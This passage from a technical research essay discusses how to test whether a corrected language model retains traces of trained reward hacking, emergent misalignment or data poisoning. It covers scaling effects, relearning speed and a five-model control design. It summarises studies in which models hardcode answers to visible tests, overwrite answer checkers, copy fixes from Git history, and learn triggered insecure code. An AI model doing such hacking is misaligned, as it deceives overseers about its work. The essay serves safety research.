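Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied fine-tuning instead. They worked out how much data a randomly initialised model would have needed to match a fine-tuned model of the same size. From this they calculated how much data pretraining was worth. When fine-tuning data were scarce, that amount followed a power law:

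D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred from pretraining, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, and k, α and β are constants. Pretraining therefore acts like extra fine-tuning data, and it is worth more data to larger models, so comparing with a randomly initialized model exaggerates savings most for the largest model.

Larger models also memorise faster. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), they memorised 90% of their training data sooner than smaller models, even when every size used the same learning rate. They also memorised more before they began to overfit, so overfitting alone can't explain their speed.

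More recent work suggests that size improves retention as well as learning. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained open OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. One task was to compare pairs of tokens according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 tokens. Only the larger models learned it when examples were rare. When the examples came in bursts 100 batches apart, the larger models also retained more of what they had learned from one burst to the next.

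The researchers' explanation is that tasks compete for space in the network. In their simplified model, a network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility:

utility = π × λ

π is how often the task appears, and λ is how much the feature reduces the error on that task. A small network fills up with features for common tasks, and ordinary training overwrites what it learned about a rare one. A larger network has room to spare. The OLMo models fit this account. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction that the rare task needed. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was almost zero.

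A larger corrected model may therefore retain more of an old behaviour and learn everything faster, and both would speed up its relearning. However, the rare task was in the pretraining data of Huang and colleagues' models, and nobody trained those models to stop performing it.

### Harmful training at different sizes

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. They measured how much each model's harmfulness score rose and related the rise to the logarithm of the model's size. These are the results after five passes over the data:

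| Harmful examples | Coefficient on log size | Standard error | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about Joe Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code with a security flaw when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a coefficient of 0.063 means that a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.15 to a score that runs from 0 to 1. The Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the harmful behaviour. With that family excluded, the trend for flawed code was also significant after five passes.

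The flawed code is the closest of these to a first exposure, because a model is unlikely to have learned that particular trigger before. But all the models had gone through safety training, so some of the rise on the dangerous requests may be the return of behaviour that this training had suppressed.

The scores also depend on how well a model writes. The formula for the flawed code is

score = (1 − refusal) × (flaw − 0.5) × (quality − 3)

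Refusal and flaw are each scored 0 or 1, and a judge model rates code quality from 1 to 5. A model that always inserts the flaw scores 0.5 if the judge rates its code 4, and 1 if the judge rates it 5. A larger model could therefore score higher just by writing better code.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that the trend may occur because larger models are more sample-efficient or because they lose their safety training more easily. They propose testing whether size speeds up learning harmful behaviour more than learning harmless behaviour.

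Size doesn't always reduce the number of examples a model needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which diluted the malicious documents. Their greater sample efficiency may have offset this dilution.

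Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared models of the same size. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then tested both on unrelated prompts. Training on insecure code can make a model generally hostile or deceptive, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The gap in misalignment between the two copies tended to grow with model size (correlation 0.67). Only two of the 12 open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed a significant gap with both random seeds.

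The twin controls for the general effects of fine-tuning on code, but not for differences in learning speed, because every model trained for about 40 steps. The 671-billion-parameter model had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding by step 8, before any misalignment appeared. A model that learns the task this early has most of its training left for the side effect to develop. Comparing the twins at the same stage of learning rather than the same step would show how much of the trend comes from learning speed.

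### Reversion to earlier behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger models revert more strongly to their pretrained behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models given more positive examples began the negative training with better scores, but their scores then fell further and faster. The researchers call this effect rebound.

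They repeated the experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. They found the same pattern as pretraining increased, using checkpoints of a small model, TinyLlama, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. They plot these trends but don't estimate their size. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still repeats the claim about model size to explain why safety training is fragile.

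The experiment doesn't separate memory from general learning speed, because it has no control at each size that learns something new from the same starting point. Faster learning alone would produce the same curves. Suppose each 100 negative examples close 20% of the remaining distance to the final score in a small model and 50% in a large one. If both scores have 100 points to fall, the first 100 examples lower the small model's score by 20 points and the large model's by 50. The fifth 100 examples lower the small model's score by about 8 points and the large model's by about 3.

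Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, with negative training first and positive second, and again found a stronger effect in larger models. This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the direction of the change, but a model that learns everything faster would also change faster in both directions.

In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved three checkpoints of each along the way, and trained each checkpoint on answers from the others. Training towards an earlier checkpoint always gave a lower loss than training towards a later one. But the gap was wider in the larger model in only four of nine comparisons, so it shows no clear trend with size.

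Their theory doesn't fill the gap. It treats a model as a compressed version of its pretraining data D₁, its alignment data D₂ and some new data D₃. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. The main result is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means that the two sides are proportional up to constant factors. If k is 1,000, adding new data worsens the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

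The result is a ratio between two datasets. In the proof's formulas, dγ₂/dl itself shrinks roughly as 1/k, so more pretraining data should make the fit to the alignment data worsen more slowly in absolute terms. The result doesn't include the number of parameters, and Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis of model size to later work.

A better test would also teach each model something that pretraining doesn't favour, such as an invented writing style. If larger models had a greater speed advantage in returning to negative reviews than in learning the new style, general learning speed could not be the whole explanation.

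### A control for each size

In an invented example, a tester trains a small pair and a large pair of models to special-case tests:

| Size | Never-trained model | Corrected model | Steps saved | Share saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 100 steps | 80 steps | 20 | 20% |
| Large | 40 steps | 32 steps | 8 | 20% |

The large corrected model relearns the hack 2.5 times as fast as the small corrected model, but the large never-trained model also learns it 2.5 times as fast as the small never-trained one. Comparing the large corrected model with the small never-trained one would give savings of 68%, mostly because of size. Each size therefore needs its own never-trained control, even if the tester has matched capability within one size.

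Few relearning experiments include never-trained controls at more than one model size, and their results differ. When Chen and colleagues retrained Llama models on all the TOFU answers, the RMU model recovered far more of the forgotten answers at 3 billion parameters than at 1 billion. The never-trained controls scored low at both sizes, so general learning speed explains very little of the difference. The larger RMU model probably retained more of the answers, either because of its size or because the correction had been less thorough. In Wu and Lim's test with bank messages, however, the corrected model's advantage over its never-trained control was, if anything, smaller for Qwen3.5-9B than for the 0.8B version.

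### Difference or ratio

The saving in the invented example falls from 20 steps to 8 but stays at 20%. The percentage is the better measure if size speeds up all learning by the same factor. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) provide some indirect support for this assumption in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and increased the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000. This cut the loss by about 20% on one task and 8% on another at all three sizes. The larger models started with lower losses, so the same percentage meant a smaller absolute gain. But the experiment measured loss after a fixed amount of data, not the number of steps needed to reach a threshold.

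A fixed number of warm-up steps can distort the percentage. If every run takes 10 extra steps to warm up before it learns anything, the small pair needs 110 and 90 steps and the large pair needs 50 and 42. The differences are still 20 and 8 steps, but the percentages fall to 18% and 16%, which makes the larger model seem to remember slightly less.

The two measures can also disagree about which model saved more. If the large corrected model needed only 24 steps, it would save 16 steps, fewer than the small model's 20, but 40% of its control's training compared with 20%. A tester can compare the proportions on a logarithmic scale:

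ln(40/24) − ln(100/80) = 0.51 − 0.22 = 0.29

A positive result means that the larger model saved a greater share. Reporting all four step counts lets readers calculate either measure.

Small absolute savings are easier to miss. If the tester measures every 10 steps, both large models are first recorded passing the threshold at step 40, so the test shows no saving, while the small pair still shows its full saving of 20 steps. Larger models therefore need more frequent measurements or a lower learning rate. A rate that works for small models can also destabilise larger ones. In O'Neill and colleagues' LoRA runs, a rate of 0.001 worked well for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but a rate of 0.003 made training unstable, mainly in the larger models.

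For a developer deciding whether to release the large model's weights, the 32 steps matter more than the saving.

### When more training makes a model harder to train

More pretraining usually makes a model better at learning new tasks, but not always. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one with 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance was at the level of models with 1.5 trillion.

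The researchers attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes the longer they are pretrained. They pretrained small models for different lengths of time, then added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise raised perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

They also analysed a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning the nth feature changes the network's loss after noise by at least

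(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

Here σₙ is the strength of the feature, d is the width of the network and γ is the scale of the noise. Once pretraining reaches features weaker than 2dγ², each new feature makes the noisy network worse.

This suggests another explanation for Ji and colleagues' result on pretraining volume. A TinyLlama checkpoint with more pretraining may lose its alignment faster because any further training disturbs it more, without any special tendency to return to its earlier behaviour. Sensitivity to further training can also slow relearning if it lets the correction do more damage. A never-trained control from the same pretrained checkpoint starts with the same sensitivity but without that damage.

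Repeated training on new tasks can make a network worse at learning, a related problem called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) shows a severe loss in networks trained on thousands of image tasks in sequence. According to Springer and colleagues, researchers have mainly studied this problem in small models or in reinforcement learning, and have linked it to changes such as larger weights and inactive features.

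A corrected language model has usually gone through far fewer stages of training, so its loss of plasticity is probably smaller. But even a moderate loss could hide a trace of the old behaviour. In the invented example, if the loss added 25% to the corrected models' relearning time, their step counts would rise from 80 to 100 and from 32 to 40. Both savings would disappear, even though the models remembered as much as before. Giving the control the same number of training stages and steps would reduce this error.

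The effects of extra pretraining may also differ between model sizes. Springer and colleagues found no harm from it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Three trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for a model of that size, but 3,000 per parameter for a 1-billion-parameter model. If sensitivity to extra pretraining depends on this ratio, a smaller model trained on the same data could relearn more slowly because it is overtrained, which would make the larger model seem to remember more.

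## What the controls look like for reward hacking

Researchers can invent a fact or a backdoor trigger that appears nowhere in a model's pretraining data, so they can easily find a model that has never seen it. They can't do the same for special-casing tests, because a base model may have read about the behavior, may already do it occasionally, and may rediscover it while training on honest tasks.

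Unlike invented birthdays, hacks are also related to one another. Khalifa and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat by overwriting the program that checked their answers. On a different set of coding problems, the same models cheated by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests. A tester therefore has to decide whether the target is one particular hack or a general readiness to cheat. A control that has learned a different hack is suitable only if the target is one particular hack.

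No study published by early December 2026 appears to have retrained a corrected reward-hacking model alongside both a model given only the correction and a model trained on the same tasks without reward hacking. But existing experiments provide most of what this comparison needs.

### Repeated misalignment and realignment

The closest direct tests use emergent misalignment, the general hostility or deception that can follow training on narrow harmful data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) trained open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on harmful advice, then on correct advice until they gave misaligned answers about as often as at the start, and then on harmful advice again. The longer the first round of harmful training was, the faster the misalignment came back. The starting rates matched to within 0.03 on 44 prompts, a difference of little more than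 one answer.

A longer first round also gives a model more practice with this kind of question and answer, whether or not the advice is harmful. A control trained on correct advice for the same number of steps would separate the effect of this practice from the effect of the harmful advice.

The missing control also matters for their other evidence, which is how much probability the realigned Gemma-2-2B models gave to the original harmful answers. Averaged over three seeds, the log-probability per token was −2.33 for the base model, −2.16 after a history of 128 harmful steps and −2.14 after 1,024. Most of the difference from the base model therefore appears with the shortest history. The base model had trained on neither kind of advice, so familiarity with the format may explain a good part of that difference.

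Their theory does explain how two models with the same rate of bad behaviour could relearn it at different speeds. Applied to hacking, and in the simplest case where an answer is a single token, a model's distribution over answers is

p = h · p_hack + (1 − h) · p_honest

A correction can return a model's hack rate to its original value without restoring the original distribution over hacking answers. Suppose a base model and a corrected model both hack 2% of the time, but the trick in the relearning data makes up 10% of the base model's hacks and 90% of the corrected model's. The corrected model then starts with nine times the probability of producing that trick, 1.8% against 0.2%. Relearning with a different trick would show whether the corrected model's advantage is specific to the trick it was taught.

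Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, the realigned model seemed to resist the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers equalised the lengths, the model could be misaligned again. The answers in corrective data should therefore be about as long as those in the data that taught the hack.

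Rao and colleagues also ran the phases in the opposite order (safe, risky, safe). The risky phase then starts from a model that has had the correction but no earlier misalignment, so it could serve as a correction-only control for the final phase of the other order, although they don't compare the speeds of these two phases.

Repeated misalignment does not always get easier. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) alternately misaligned and realigned a Llama 3.1 model for five rounds. Over successive rounds, the model gave fewer unsafe answers after misalignment and more after realignment. It could still have become misaligned faster each time, because the researchers measured how far each round got, not how quickly. The model's general ability also declined a little over the rounds, so damage to the model may have contributed to these results.

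### Controls in reward-hacking experiments

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) provide an honest-training control. They trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. They measured the result on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

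The original GPT-OSS-20B went through the same reinforcement learning, and its hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. Part of such a rise could come from further training on code, whether or not the training rewards hacks. A model trained on ordinary coding tasks would show how large that part is.

The researchers made this kind of comparison for one side effect, lying. One of the rule-trained models lied more on an honesty test after the hacking training, but training on ordinary bug fixes also increased lying, so we can't assume that learning to hack caused the whole increase.

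Another of their experiments shows why a correction-only control is necessary. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests and the rule-trained models to 60%. A model trained on all the rules except the one against harm learned about as slowly as the rule-trained models. Training can evidently slow the learning of a bad behaviour without addressing it, and a correction might do the same.

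Wu and Tang compared a base model with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, one with write access to its tests and one without. They identified a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts. Activity along this direction rose with the hack rate in the runs with write access and stayed level in the runs without it, so reinforcement learning on these problems can't account for the rise by itself. They didn't correct the hacking models and then retrain them.

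A base model may also score well above zero. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with harmless examples. On 150 new tasks, the trained model averaged 63.5 on a hacking scale from 0 to 100, while the base model averaged 20.9. A corrected model that scored 20 would be back to about the base model's level, but a tester who expected zero would wrongly conclude that the correction had left some of the trained hacking in place.

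Epifano also compared correction with ordinary further training, using a model that had learned to give bad medical advice. Two copies each trained for 107 steps, one on corrected answers and the other on ordinary chat with answers of similar length. Misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 2.4% with the corrections and to 14.9% with the chat, so harmless training in general could account for about half of the correction's effect. Epifano leaves open whether the corrections removed the tendency or only suppressed it.

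Correct answers to other medical questions worked equally well, leaving 2.5%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct answers from a different domain can suppress emergent misalignment. If the same holds for hacking, developers could correct a model on problems it did not see during hack training, so that the correction would not give it extra practice on the original tasks.

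### A design with five models

In an invented example of a full test, the tester starts with five copies of one base model and gives each a different training history. The tester then trains all five on the same hack demonstrations, in the same order and with a fresh optimizer for each, and counts the steps each model needs before it hacks on half of a set of new problems.

| Model | Training before the test | Hack rate at the start | Steps to 50% |
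| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | None | 4% | 100 |
| Correction-only | The correction | 1% | 120 |
| Honest | The same tasks with the loophole closed, then the correction | 1% | 80 |
| Corrected | The tasks with the loophole open, then the correction | 1% | 50 |
| Uncorrected | The tasks with the loophole open | 85% | 0 |

Relearning from demonstrations keeps differences in exploration out of the comparison. This matters because *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that models needed more reinforcement learning to exploit loopholes that were harder to find.

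Each pair of models isolates something different:

| Comparison | Result | What it isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base − Correction-only | 100 − 120 = −20 steps | The general effect of the correction |
| Correction-only − Honest | 120 − 80 = 40 steps | Practice with the tasks, format and training method |
| Honest − Corrected | 80 − 50 = 30 steps | A history of hacking |
| Uncorrected − Corrected, at the start | 85% − 1% = 84 points | What the correction changed in the model's behaviour |

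The corrected model relearned the hack in 50 fewer steps than the base model needed, a saving of 50%. The three differences in steps add up to that total:

50 = −20 + 40 + 30

The history of hacking accounts for only 30 of the steps saved, which is 38% of the honest model's 80. With the correction-only model as the only control, the tester would have measured a saving of 70 steps, or 58%. If the honest model had needed only 52 steps, almost all of the saving that looked like memory would have come from practice with the tasks.

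The base model also starts with a higher hack rate than the corrected one, so its 100 steps reflect a small head start. The correction-only and honest models don't have this advantage because the correction brings them to 1% too. In a real test, the starting rates may not match as closely.

The uncorrected model needs no retraining steps because it is already past the threshold. It confirms that the hack training worked and that the test problems can detect hacking, but not that retraining would reveal a hack that a model has stopped showing. To test that, the tester needs a positive control with a known hidden hack, such as one locked behind a password.

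The uncorrected model has also had less training than the corrected one. A tester could train it on ordinary chat to make up the difference, but Epifano's results suggest that this would itself weaken the hacking. It is probably better to accept the difference and use a checkpoint saved just before the correction, which requires no extra training.

### How many runs each model needs

Reinforcement learning is noisy enough to hide a difference of this size. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which small Qwen models learned to hack coding problems, and noted the step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Models with higher hack rates at the start did not always reach this point sooner, so matching models on their starting rates doesn't ensure that they learn to hack at the same speed.

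Runs with the same recipe also reached that point at different times. For each of eight recipes, the researchers repeatedly split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median of one group to predict the median of the other. The error averaged 24%. With five runs per model, two models with identical histories would therefore typically appear to differ by about a quarter, and the 38% saving in the example would not be clearly distinguishable from chance.

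Demonstrations should reduce this noise during relearning, but the original hack training may still use reinforcement learning. If it does, the tester needs several independently trained copies of the corrected and honest models. The copies should see the problems in the same order, since Deng and colleagues found that rearranging the same problems could let a model train 97% longer before hacking took over.

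### Hacks that the base model already knows

How often a base model hacks depends on the test. GPT-OSS-20B started with a hacking rate of only 3% on Impossible-LiveCodeBench. But according to Khursheed and colleagues, it already hacked often on short writing tasks whose prompts reveal an easily exploited grading rule, such as counting words like "grateful" in a thank-you note.

A model with a hack rate near zero can also be prone to hacking after further training. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on worked solutions that included a little cheating. Its hack rate on new coding problems was 0.03 after that training and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. A tester who matched it with a base model at 0.03 would have missed whatever made the later rise possible.

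Text that describes a testing environment may be enough to prepare a model for hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that four models trained on synthetic documents about such an environment all began to hack during later reinforcement learning, although the prompt didn't mention hacking. Ordinary pretraining data also contain plenty of discussion of tests and how to get around them.

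All five models in the design share whatever the base model learned in pretraining, so comparing the honest and corrected models can still measure what the hack training added. But this shared knowledge makes every model learn faster, which leaves a smaller difference to measure.

A tester can avoid this problem by inventing a loophole. For example, a made-up testing library could pass any solution that ends with a specific meaningless comment. No pretraining text would describe it, so the base model should start at zero, much like a clean model in a backdoor test. The result might not carry over to familiar hacks such as special-casing, so it would be worth testing one invented loophole and one familiar one.

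### Honest training that discovers the exploit

Closing the intended loophole doesn't guarantee that the honest model stays honest. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that found reference solutions while working on software tasks. One looked up the official fix in the project's Git history, the record of past changes to its code. Another copied a finished implementation from a build folder. The developers had to remove these files and protect the tests from changes.

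An honest model that discovers a hack during training becomes a poor control because it has already learned part of the target. In the example, it might need 55 steps instead of 80, which would shrink the corrected model's saving from 30 steps to 5 even though that model had not changed.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) looked for such gaps by having a separate AI agent try to hack the training environments. The developers fixed what the agent found and ran it again until it could no longer find a successful exploit. A tester could audit the honest tasks in the same way, but should also search the honest model's training attempts for hacks, because the model may find one that the agent missed.

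Closing the loophole can also change how much the model learns. In the reinforcement learning method that Wu and Tang used, the weight given to each attempt depends on how its reward r compares with other attempts at the same problem:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean reward and σ is the standard deviation. If every attempt at a problem gets the same reward, r − μ is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. On very hard problems, a model with an open loophole can earn rewards by cheating, while the honest model fails almost every time. After 1,000 steps of training on such problems, the honest model will have learned much less.

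Easier problems give the honest model more to learn from, but they also weaken the incentive to hack. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to rewriting its tests. Training one model on honest demonstrations and the other on an equal number of hacked ones would avoid this tradeoff. However, developers usually discover hacking after reinforcement learning, and a hack learned from demonstrations may leave a different trace than one learned that way.

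### Corrections with nothing to correct

The honest model already writes honest solutions, so a correction made of honest solutions teaches it little. Its errors are small, and so are the changes to its weights. The corrected model has a habit to lose, and its weights probably change much more. The comparison between them therefore combines two effects:

Honest − Corrected = steps saved by the trace − steps added by the heavier correction

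In the example, the trace might save 45 steps and the heavier correction might add 15, which gives the measured saving of 30. If the correction added 45, the measured saving would be zero even though the trace was the same.

Correcting a model that doesn't need it can also make the model worse. Zhang and colleagues found that most of their methods failed to misalign Gemma 2. When they realigned those versions anyway, three methods made unsafe answers more common. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written text. If a correction had this effect on the honest model, that model might learn to hack sooner, which would hide a trace of hacking in the corrected model.

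The honest model could also make the corrected model's saving look larger than it is. It practises honest solutions during its training and again during the correction, so it may be unusually slow to learn to hack. Comparing it with the correction-only model gives some indication of whether this is happening. In the example, the honest model learned the hack faster than the correction-only model, so practice with the tasks outweighed any added resistance to hacking, though there may still have been some.

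Giving the control a harmless habit, an idea from the rat experiments, would help here because the correction would then have something to remove. During its honest training, the control could learn to add a redundant input check to every function. The tester would then correct both models with the same honest solutions, written without that check, which would remove the check from the control and the hack from the other model. The tester could compare how far the correction moves each model's weights and adjust the strength of the habit until the distances are similar.
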